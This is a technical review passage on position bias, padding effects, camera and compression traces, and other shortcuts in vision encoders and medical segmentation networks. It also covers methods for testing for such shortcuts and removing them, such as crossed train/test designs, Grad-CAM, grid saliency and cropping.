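Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, found a position bias in DINOv3, a Meta encoder that turns images into features other software can use for many tasks. It learned these features from images without labels (self-supervised learning). The team took an image with a mask marking a region, such as a dog's ear, and searched a second image for patches with similar features. Patches on the left of one image tended to match patches on the left of the other, whatever they showed. The false matches were mostly in plain areas such as uniform background, which have little content to outweigh position.

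Suppose a patch of sky has the features (3, 1, 0) and a patch of grass in the same corner of another image has (3, 0, 1), where the first number encodes the corner. Their cosine similarity is 9/10, so they look nearly identical. Without the first number, their similarity is 0.

In a real encoder, position is spread over many numbers, so the team had to find the right directions first:

1. They fed the encoder an image of random noise. Noise contains no objects, so the patterns in its features mostly reflect position.
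2. They used singular value decomposition to find the 500 directions that account for most of these features. Features in the large version of DINOv3 have 1,024 dimensions.
3. They subtracted from every real feature its component along those directions. With the features as the rows of a matrix F and the directions as the columns of B, the result is F(I − BBᵀ).

They used the corrected features only to match patches between images. They kept the original features for grouping patches within one image, because the spatial structure helps there.

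The table shows the effect of the correction alone. GF-SAM is an earlier method that uses matched points to prompt a separate segmentation model, and the team ran it with DINOv3 features.

| Test | Measure | Original features | Position removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, the team's own method | mIoU | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Chest X-rays, GF-SAM | mIoU | 56.1% | 60.0% |
| Skin lesions, GF-SAM | mIoU | 50.9% | 51.8% |
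| Matching points between photographs, base DINOv3 | Points placed correctly | 59.8% | 66.4% |
| Matching points between photographs, large DINOv3 | Points placed correctly | 66.4% | 68.6% |

The 7.5-point gain in the paper's abstract is the complete method's improvement over earlier methods, so it shouldn't be credited to the correction.

Removing position information raised the scores in both medical rows. This is a little surprising, because lungs sit in much the same place in every X-ray and photographers centre skin lesions, so position ought to help. Perhaps a patch at the same coordinate is often close to the right tissue but not on it.

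These results are stronger evidence that position affects the masks than reading position out of the features would be, because the masks improved when the team removed the signal. Removing half the dimensions at random would more likely have made the masks worse. An alternative method, averaging the features over 12 flipped and warped copies of each image, reached 56.5% on everyday objects but took 12 passes through the encoder.

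In *Lens* (2026), Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues tested the same correction on satellite images, where a patch's position within a tile should be almost unrelated to the land it shows. They searched for each patch's best match in another tile. With the original features, the match was at the same grid position 5.2% of the time, compared with 0.39% by chance. The correction reduced this to 0.8%. When they used one clicked example to find all land of the same type, the correction raised the mean F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly included pixels, from 0.276 to 0.349. They report that switching off the position code makes the features worse, because the encoder learned to work with it. Other developers have begun to use the correction routinely, for example in *DINO-KNN* (2026), a segmentation method that needs no training.

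### Do DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ?

Pawlowsky and colleagues measured how well a linear model could predict a patch's coordinates from its features in a range of encoders. They used 100 electron microscope images of materials such as powders and fibres, which look much the same everywhere. They fitted the model on about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on the rest. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

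| Encoder | Position code | Self-supervised | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | Rotary | Yes | 0.97 |
| DINOv2, small | Learned | Yes | 0.86 |
| DINOv2, base | Learned | Yes | 0.76 |
| Masked autoencoder | Learned | Yes | 0.79 |
| SAM | Learned | At first | 0.77 |
| CLIP | Learned | No | 0.12 |
| EVA02 | Rotary | No | 0.09 |
| ImageNet classifier | Learned | No | 0.07 |

Both kinds of code appear at both the top and the bottom of the table, so training seems to matter more than the code. SAM is a segmentation model whose encoder was trained first with self-supervision and then on masks. Its high score may come from the first stage, or labelling every pixel may itself encourage a network to track position.

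Cuttano and colleagues describe DINOv2's position bias as much weaker than DINOv3's, and their correction improved DINOv2's point matching by only 0.3 percentage points. Pawlowsky and colleagues also find a weaker position signal in DINOv2 than in DINOv3, but DINOv2's R² of 0.76 to 0.86 is still high. The results probably differ because the tests measure different things. A linear model can pick out position even when it makes up a small part of the features, whereas matching compares all the features, so a small part barely affects the result. DINOv2's position signal may therefore do little harm in matching but still mislead a classifier trained on its features.

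The teams also offer different reasons for DINOv3's stronger bias. Cuttano and colleagues suspect Gram anchoring, a training step that keeps the relations between patch features stable. Pawlowsky and colleagues point out that DINOv2 receives its position code only at the start, while DINOv3 receives a rotary code in every layer. In their measurements, individual features became less positional with depth in DINOv2 and more positional in DINOv3. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a study of automated electron microscopy, found the same increase in DINOv3 on 45 images. But EVA02 also has a rotary code and hardly encodes position, so the code can't be the whole explanation. Testing the two explanations would require training DINOv3 from scratch without Gram anchoring or without the rotary code.

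### Replacing the position code with ALiBi

A rotary position code may not prevent this bias, even though it encodes relative rather than absolute positions. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output each patch's coordinates from a fixed random input. The layer succeeded with a learned or rotary code, but failed with ALiBi or no code.

They then replaced the original position codes in DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of ALiBi that measures distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined. Every patch then has the same set of distances to the others, so none is closer to an edge. (Toroidal padding does something similar for a convolutional network.) The distance penalty is mild, since a patch at the greatest possible distance still gets 37% of the weight of an equally good match at zero distance.

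The team set the original encoder's four most positional features to zero, then trained each altered encoder to reproduce the result. The remaining features still contained information about position, but the altered encoders couldn't reproduce it. R² fell to −0.06 for DINOv2 and −0.31 for DINOv3, both worse than guessing the average. As a control, the team repeated the training with a fixed code that gives each position its own pattern of waves, and the bias returned.

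Replacing DINOv2's position code with ALiBi, or removing it, made almost no difference to segmentation of everyday photographs. A simple classifier on top of the model reached an mIoU of 76.2% on PASCAL VOC with the original code, 76.9% with ALiBi and 75.7% with no code. The original classifier apparently ignored position, although position was easy to read from the features. Its score fell only to 76.0% when the team shifted the photographs, wrapping whatever left one side around to the other, and then moved the features back into place. For race in chest X-rays, Glocker and colleagues similarly distinguished between what the features contain and what the classifier uses. Pawlowsky and colleagues expect classifiers to ignore position whenever the training set is large enough for the position effects to average out.

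The result was very different with few labels. The team used software to draw short scribbles on five microscope images of nickel alloys, labeling the pixels under them as one of three classes. They trained a classifier on those pixels, using DINOv2 features and standard edge and texture filters, and tested it on 17 other images.

| Amount of labelling | mIoU, original DINOv2 | mIoU, DINOv2 with ALiBi |
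|---|---|---|
| Fewest scribbles | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Best score | 0.69 | 0.75 |

With a small sample of scribbles, most of those for one class may fall on the left by chance, which creates a shortcut: "left" predicts that class in training but not on the next image. The altered encoder may differ in other ways too, so position needn't explain the whole gap. However, on images of battery electrodes, the classifier with original DINOv2 features failed to predict some classes in the centre or at the bottom, which position bias explains well.

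More data wouldn't fix the problem with skin lesions, because the lesion is in the middle of nearly every training image. The microscope result makes it plausible that a transformer would learn the same shortcut as the U-Net, but that result comes from a different kind of image and a much smaller set of labels.

ALiBi also has drawbacks. On images about 2.5 times as wide as any in training, the altered DINOv2 responded more to local colour and texture and no longer grouped the parts of large objects together. Its memory use for a 1500×1500 image rose from 240 to 765 MB. Removing positional information could also lower accuracy on layered materials, where position is informative.

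### Padding that dilutes attention

Zero padding can harm a transformer even when it carries no information about position. The clearest measurements come from *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (May 2026), which studies rectal tumours in MRI scans. Its transformers were pretrained on CT scans, and the main one, SMIT, took input blocks 128 slices deep. The median MRI scan had only 93 slices after resampling, so zeros had to fill 27% of the depth (1 − 93/128). Padding was needed for 78.1% of the test scans.

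Scans with more padding tended to get worse masks, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between the padded fraction and surface Dice, which measures how well the outlines agree to within 2 mm, was −0.21. This accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks between scans. Scans with few slices may also be harder to segment for other reasons.

The proposed mechanism, which the researchers call attention dilution, follows from the softmax. A token's attention weights add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so any padding takes some attention away from tissue. SMIT compares tokens within 4×4×4 windows. If one of a window's four layers is padding and all the match scores are equal, padding takes a quarter of each token's attention.

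The index for attention lost to padding is based on entropy, which describes how widely attention is spread. Each attention weight α contributes −α log α, and the index is padding's share of the total, counting only the attention paid by tokens that contain tissue. If a token gives weights of 0.5 and 0.25 to two pieces of tissue and 0.25 to padding, the three contributions are equal. The index is then 0.33 although padding received only 0.25 of the attention, so it shouldn't be read as the percentage of attention lost.

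The remedy was to fine-tune and run SMIT on blocks 64 slices deep instead of 128. The average index in its deepest stage fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Surface Dice rose by 0.025 on the same scans, with the largest gains where padding had filled at least half the block, and computation fell by 56%. A second model, Swin UNETR, had used blocks only 96 slices deep, so it had less padding to remove. Its surface Dice rose by 0.005, which could be chance. This pattern supports the explanation, although a shallower block also changes how much of the body the network processes at once.

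Transformers can also add zero padding internally. Swin UNETR's windows are seven tokens wide, but with the new blocks its feature maps were 32, 16 and 8 tokens deep, so the software padded them to 35, 21 and 14.

All the patients had rectal cancer, so the amount of padding couldn't have indicated whether a tumour was present. The padded slices contain no tissue, so labelling them "background" is correct. But if the network had also learned to associate nearby slices with background, it would miss tumour next to the padding, and average scores for whole tumours can't reveal that. The researchers suggest comparing their remedy with one that excludes padding from the attention calculation, which would end the dilution without changing the size of the block.

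### Traces of cameras and file formats

Encoders also pick up signals that people cannot see in an image. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, including both convolutional networks and transformers. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features to identify how an image had been processed. With some encoders trained, like CLIP, to match images with captions, the classifier was over 80% accurate at distinguishing six JPEG compression settings, three levels of sharpening or three amounts of resizing. Guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two.

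To test for traces of the camera, the team covered the central 95% of each photograph so that the encoders couldn't infer the manufacturer from the subject. All the caption-trained encoders still picked the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%. Random guessing would be correct 11% of the time.

Ramos and colleagues then tested whether these traces affect results. They photographed 730 objects and scenes under the same conditions with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner in a collection. An encoder could find almost every partner when the other photographs came from the partner's type of camera, but fewer than 85% when they came from the query's type. In a second test, they classified each image by its most similar training images. For some encoders, accuracy changed considerably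 depending on whether the training images with the same compression as the test image belonged to the right class or the wrong ones.

Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to camera traces and self-supervised ones the least. The ranking was roughly reversed for position, with CLIP near the bottom and the DINO family near the top. A developer who switches from a caption-trained encoder to a self-supervised one to avoid bias from camera traces may therefore introduce more position bias.

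In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues traced the sensitivity to the training data. In a large collection of web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so camera settings help predict the subject. To test whether such links matter, the team assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how many of its images used that setting. The stronger the link, the more the trained networks depended on compression. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images that used their class's assigned setting. These results meet all three conditions for a shortcut. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera manufacturer, which the team hadn't manipulated.

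They tried two remedies on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. One randomly changes the colours of the training images, converts them to greyscale or blurs them. The other adds a layer after training to make compression settings harder to infer from the features. The last three columns of the table show the gap, in percentage points, between results when the trace favours the right answers and results when it favours the wrong ones.

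| Remedy | Accuracy | Compression | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Changed training images | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Even without a remedy the gaps are only a few points, and they come from arrangements that the team designed to be extreme.

Neither study tested segmentation, so they don't show that a camera or file trace can change a mask. Stojnić and colleagues say that how strongly the traces affect other tasks is still an open question. Compression and camera settings leave marks over the whole picture, which wouldn't help a network draw an outline. The marks could still influence which class it gives a region, as scenery influenced the classification of birds in the study by Achara and colleagues. In an ordinary classifier, compression became harder to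 detect in the deepest layers. A U-Net might retain more of the trace because it passes features from its early layers straight to the expanding path.

A simple first test would be to save one image at two compression settings and compare the predicted masks. A difference wouldn't prove that the network had learned a shortcut, because compression also removes fine detail. Matching pairs from different scanners are hard to get, because someone has to scan the same patient twice.

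## Testing for reliance on an artefact and removing it

If removing a caliper mark changes a model's predicted mask, the model may have learned a shortcut, or it may just handle unfamiliar images badly. An ordinary test set can't distinguish between these explanations, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that it often contains the same spurious correlations as the training images. A better test varies the artefact in both training and testing.

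### The crossed test

Suppose a hospital has saved every fetal head image twice, before and after the sonographer placed calipers. A developer trains one network on the marked versions and another on the clean versions, with the same settings. Both networks outline the head in both versions of a separate set of test images, and the developer scores all the masks against one expert outline per image. The Dice scores below are invented.

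| | Tested with marks | Tested without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with marks | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Trained without marks | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The network trained with marks scores 0.90 on marked images but only 0.78 when the marks are missing. The clean images aren't too hard to segment, because the other network scores 0.88 on them. This suggests that the first network depends on the marks. A developer with only marked test images would see scores of 0.90 and 0.87 and choose the first network, even though it scores 0.10 lower than the other in a live scan, where the marks are missing.

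If both networks scored 0.10 lower without marks, the clean images would probably be harder for some unrelated reason. If each network did much better on the kind of image it trained on, both might just be sensitive to anything unfamiliar. To tell whether this is the case, the developer could move the calipers slightly outside the skull. A network that uses the calipers to place its outline should shift the outline towards them, while one that is only sensitive to unfamiliar images would not be expected to err in that direction.

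*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) ran a similar conflict test on a classifier. It added a patch to some of the training photographs of dogs, then tested the classifier on ships with the patch and dogs without it. Accuracy on both fell as the patch became more common in training. In segmentation, the equivalent errors would be a false region where a mark is present and a missed region where it is absent. The thyroid experiment by Yao and colleagues tested every combination of training and test conditions, but its model predicted bounding boxes, and its unmarked training images had their marks erased rather than being clean originals.

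Scores from two training runs of the same network can differ by a point or more, so the developer should train each network in the table several times. The developer should also compare scores image by image, since a small average drop can come from a few images where the predicted mask disappears.

### When there are no clean originals

Most archives keep only the marked image, so the developer has to erase the marks, which also damages the pixels around them. To estimate the effect of that damage, the developer can run a control that leaves the marks in place and erases patches of the same number, size and shape. The patches should lie on an unmarked stretch of the same outline, because erasing plain background would barely affect the network's accuracy.

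Suppose, again with invented numbers, that erasing the marks lowers the Dice score from 0.90 to 0.78 and erasing the control patches lowers it to 0.86. If the two effects add up, the editing accounts for about 0.04 of the drop and the missing marks for about 0.08. If a drawn ellipse covers the whole outline, no unmarked stretch is left to use, and the developer needs the original images without marks.

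### Testing for position

To test for reliance on position, the developer trains one network on centred objects and another on objects in varied places, then tests both on centred and off-centre objects. The test images should be windows cut from larger pictures, so that the object stays whole and keeps its size. For a U-Net with four pooling layers, moving the window in multiples of 16 pixels prevents downsampling alone from changing the mask.

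The share of object pixels that the network misses in each band of distance from the border is a safer measure than Dice, which tends to be low where there are few object pixels. False-positive pixels have to be counted separately. It also helps to compare a shift that brings the object to the border with a shift of the same length that doesn't. If both shifts reduce accuracy equally, the network does better on centred objects, whereas a drop from only the first shift means the problem is at the border.

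To show that zero padding is the cause, the developer still has to repeat the test with networks trained with a different padding, as Szabó and Horváth did with digits.

### What an average Dice score hides

Suppose a network has a Dice score of 0.90 on most lesions but finds only half of any lesion that touches the border, which gives a score of 0.67. If one lesion in ten touches the border, the average is still 0.88, so images with and without the artefact need separate scores.

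Dice also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If a network outlines a 1,000-pixel waterbird perfectly but labels 300 of the pixels "landbird", its Dice score for "waterbird" is 0.82. A network that labels those 300 pixels "background" gets the same score.

Achara and colleagues separate these errors by dividing the pixels of the true object into three shares that add up to 1: correct, flipped (given the wrong object class) and missed (labelled as background). Their Flip measure is

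Flip = object pixels given the wrong object class / all object pixels

It is 0.3 for the first network above and 0 for the second.

They tested U-Nets on images of birds on land or water and of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. The training sets either paired animals and scenes evenly or matched them in 95% of images, and were almost the same size. The test images contained every pairing equally often. The table gives the range over eight settings, which combine two encoders with four training methods.

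| Images | Training | Flipped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Balanced | 3.6–6.1% | 2.2–3.7% |
| Birds | 95% matched | 10.0–12.6% | 2.7–4.5% |
| Cats and dogs | Balanced | 2.5–14.9% | 7.0–15.1% |
| Cats and dogs | 95% matched | 3.3–11.6% | 8.3–13.2% |

For birds, flips rose in all eight settings and by much more than misses. Half of the test images break the usual pairing, so if flips didn't rise in the other half, the network whose overall flip rate went from 5.7% to 12.6% must have flipped roughly 20% or more of the bird pixels in the mismatched images. For cats and dogs, flips rose in six settings and fell in two.

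Two of the training methods were meant as remedies. One gave more weight to the group of images with the highest error, and the other replaced parts of the background. Neither brought the share of bird pixels that flipped below 10% when 95% of the training images were matched.

The cue in both collections was scenery, not a pipeline artefact. Flips also can't occur in a collection with only one kind of lesion, and the missed share matters most there.

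Achara and colleagues also replaced each bird with a flat patch of average colour. Networks trained on 95% matched images still located the birds with an IoU of about 0.80 or more. They take this as evidence that networks can locate a bird from the background alone, but the patch had the bird's exact shape, so the networks may have segmented the patch itself.

For images without a true mask, they propose a risk score. At each pixel labelled as an object, it rescales the probabilities of the two object classes to add up to 1 and computes their entropy:

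r = −p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂

If a network gives a pixel 60% for waterbird, 20% for landbird and 20% for background, rescaling the two bird probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25, and r is 0.56. The maximum is 0.69, when the two bird classes are equally likely. The image's score is the average of r over all pixels labelled as an object. When Achara and colleagues sorted test images by this score, flips were close to zero at low scores and rose sharply at high scores.

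The score can help choose images for a person to check, but it measures only uncertainty between two classes. A network that confidently follows a misleading cue would get a low score, and the average excludes missed tissue.

### What a heat map can show

Developers often look for shortcuts by mapping the parts of an image that seem to influence the output. A common method for classifiers is Grad-CAM, which Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted to segmentation:

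1. The user chooses some output pixels, such as those of one organ, and adds up their scores for the class.
2. For each feature map Aᵏ in a chosen layer, the method calculates how much a small change at each position would alter that sum. The average over all positions is the map's weight αₖ.
3. The heat map is the weighted sum Σ αₖAᵏ, with negative values set to zero.

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so the heat map highlights every place where an important feature is active. Vinogradova and colleagues note that the highlighted area can extend beyond the receptive field of the pixels being explained. A caliper mark could therefore be highlighted even if it is too far away to affect those pixels. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) also notes that Grad-CAM can highlight regions that don't contribute to the prediction, and adapts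 a variant designed to avoid this.

How informative an explanation map is also depends on the layer it comes from. In a U-Net trained on street scenes, Vinogradova and colleagues found the layers at the bottom of the network most informative, while maps from later layers looked increasingly like the mask. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) used the final decoder layer and explained only the pixels inside the predicted mask. It states that this highlights the regions responsible for the polyp's segmentation rather than background artefacts. But such a map would tend to resemble the polyp whether or not the network also used an artefact.

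*Ultrasound segmentation analysis via distinct and completed anatomical borders* (Gonzalez Duque, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps from three ultrasound segmentation networks. The highlights were spread widely for a U-Net, focused more on borders for a U-Net with attention, and followed the patches for a transformer. The researchers judged that maps for the whole background didn't contain enough information to analyse the networks. They didn't test measurement marks.

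A saliency map that highlights a caliper is therefore a reason to run a crossed test, but it can't replace one. The same applies to the saliency map that Lin and colleagues showed their reviewers, which is weaker evidence than their screen recordings.

### Methods that change the input or the features

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, build the heat map by changing the image. Their method replaces everything outside an object with a plain colour, then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's confidence. It minimises

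λ × (amount of surroundings restored) + (average loss of confidence inside the object)

where λ sets how strongly it favours a small area.

Grid saliency was tested on images of digits with one background texture in the top half and another in the bottom half. In training, one digit always appeared with a particular texture. U-Nets segmented that digit clearly worse on images without this pairing, so they had learned to rely on the texture. Grid saliency placed over 90% of its highlights in the half with that texture, while three gradient-based methods placed about 50% there, no better than chance.

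The method also works on photographs. In one, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and removing the surroundings corrected the label. The digit maps had only 4×4 cells, each 16 pixels wide, which is too coarse to isolate a small caliper cross. The method also leaves the object intact, so it can't test marks inside the outline.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, measure how much each of a network's features contributes to a prediction. Their method, L-CRP, starts from the object's score and passes it back layer by layer as relevance, divided in proportion to what each value contributed. If a value contributed 3 of the 10 units that entered the next layer's neuron, it gets 30% of that neuron's relevance. Tracing a single feature's relevance back to the image shows which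 parts of the image contributed through that feature. In one photograph, the network identified a horse partly from a hurdle, through a feature that responds to vertical bars.

Dreyer and colleagues applied L-CRP to two segmentation networks, a U-Net and DeepLabV3+. To check how well L-CRP ranks features, they switched off the ones it ranked most relevant and measured how much the output changed. Switching off a feature tests whether the network uses it more directly than a heat map does, but a feature may respond to several things, and switching it off removes its response to all of them.

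### Recent methods tested on classifiers

Several newer methods take a measurement over a whole collection of images instead of inspecting them one at a time. Their published tests are on classification, so their value for segmentation is still unknown.

OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations*, compares the model under examination with one trained for the same task on more balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. It ranks the regions of the image by their importance to each model, then measures how well the examined model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's after removing what the balanced model explains.

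With strongly biased training data, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, and it fell as the training data became more balanced. However, a simple classifier could predict gender from the face model's features almost equally well throughout, with an AUROC of 0.98 for the most biased data and 0.97 for the balanced data.

OSCAR needs images that line up approximately, so it suits a dark corner or a padded border better than calipers, whose position varies with the organ. A follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026), keeps a separate map for each image and groups images with similar patterns. This approach might suit marks whose position varies, though the follow-up's tests didn't include calipers.

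In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the variation in a layer's features each suspected cue explains after accounting for the others. They pasted a microscope-lens artefact into melanoma images and examined a classifier trained without it. A standard probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact, while ICON attributed less than 1%. In classifiers trained with the artefact, ICON attributed up to 43% to it.

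In *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with that of Lin and colleagues, studied fetal ultrasound. They compared the weights that one classifier uses to recognise standard planes with those that a second classifier uses to recognise the scanner from the same features. The second classifier recognised the scanner well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the two sets of weights hardly correlated. The correlation rose when the researchers selected training images so that each plane came mostly from one scanner. They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show whether the network infers the plane from the scanner or the scanner from the plane.

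### Cropping heart scans

Studies of heart MRI have measured in detail how well cropping works as a remedy in segmentation. Networks trained mostly on scans of White people outline the heart less accurately in Black people. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR*, looked for the cause in scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched by age and sex.

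A classifier identified race correctly in 95.9% of full images and 91.3% of images with the heart blurred. Its accuracy was only 55.4% on images cropped to the heart, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of the difference between the groups therefore lies outside the heart. Body fat is a likely source, but the evidence for it is weaker. The classifier's heat maps were brightest on parts of the body outside the heart in 42% of test images and on imaging artefacts in 50%. These maps also describe the race classifier rather than the segmentation network.

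The researchers could read race from the segmentation networks' features with about 95% accuracy, whatever the racial mix of the training data, even when the networks were trained on only one group and so couldn't have learned a link between race and the labels. Cropping the images and retraining the networks was a better test of what affects the masks. It narrowed the gap in Dice scores but didn't close it.

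Fat is part of the patient, so it isn't a pipeline artefact. It may not be a shortcut either, because the study doesn't show that fat predicts which pixels belong to the heart. A network trained mainly on one group may just segment poorly when the surroundings are unfamiliar, which would be domain shift. Cropping could help with either a shortcut or domain shift.

*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) trained networks on images from 4,221 White and only 15 Black volunteers, to make the bias large. The study cropped the images in two ways. One used the expert's outline to find the heart, which isn't possible in practice. The other used one network to find the heart and a second to segment the cropped image. The table gives median Dice scores and the gaps the study reports.

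| Test data | Cropping | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | None | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.050 |
| Same source as training | From expert outline | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.028 |
| Same source as training | Automatic | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.021 |
| London hospital | None | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.007 |
| London hospital | From expert outline | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.014 |
| London hospital | Automatic | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.014 |

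On data from the same source, automatic cropping more than halved the gap in scores between Black and White volunteers because errors shrank for both groups. The shortfall from a perfect score was about 1.5 times as large for Black volunteers as for White volunteers both before and after cropping. Training the network more often on the 15 Black volunteers, without cropping, reduced the gap to 0.003.

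The hospital data can't show whether cropping removes bias, because the gap was already small and not statistically significant before cropping. The gaps were larger after cropping, but with only 84 patients they weren't significant either. Cropping raised the Dice score of both groups by 0.024 to 0.045. Oversampling without cropping, which had worked very well on the original source, brought no improvement here.

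The best crop size is also uncertain. Automatic cropping beat the expert-based crop on data from the original source, and Lee and colleagues suggest that its larger boxes kept useful context. But the expert-based crop did better on the hospital data.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method depends partly on where the artefact lies. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) distinguish artefacts with a clear location, such as rulers, from diffuse ones, such as a scanner's effect on brightness. They warn that masking an artefact that overlaps the relevant tissue can remove useful information.

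| Problem | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text or other distractions outside the target | Crop or mask them in training and in use | Whether the crop ever cuts the target |
| Marks on the target, clean copies available | Train on the clean copies | Whether the clean images cover the same kinds of patient |
| Marks on the target, no clean copies | Inpaint the marks, and also some unmarked patches | Whether traces of the repair still predict the label |
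| Targets always centred for no anatomical reason | Vary the position and size of training crops | False positives near the border |
| Effects of scanner or compression | Vary contrast, blur and compression in training | Whether fine detail survives |
| Padding, tile statistics or position codes | Change that part of the network and retrain | Scores near borders and seams |
| A sound cue that depends on the camera | Give the network the camera's measurements | How errors in the measurements affect the output |

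Inpainting some unmarked patches as well is meant to make traces of inpainting less useful for locating the removed marks. Varying an artefact in the training images is often safer than trying to erase it completely, because with enough variation the artefact no longer reliably predicts the label.

Changing the network makes most sense when the cue arises inside it, because editing the image files cannot remove the zeros that padding adds between layers. But it does not remove any bias in the images themselves, such as centred lesions.

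After any remedy, the developer needs to repeat the crossed test on the new network and treat the remedy's side effects as possible artefacts too. In Noor and Arifin's zoom experiment, for instance, a network trained on enlarged crops learned to use blur as a cue.
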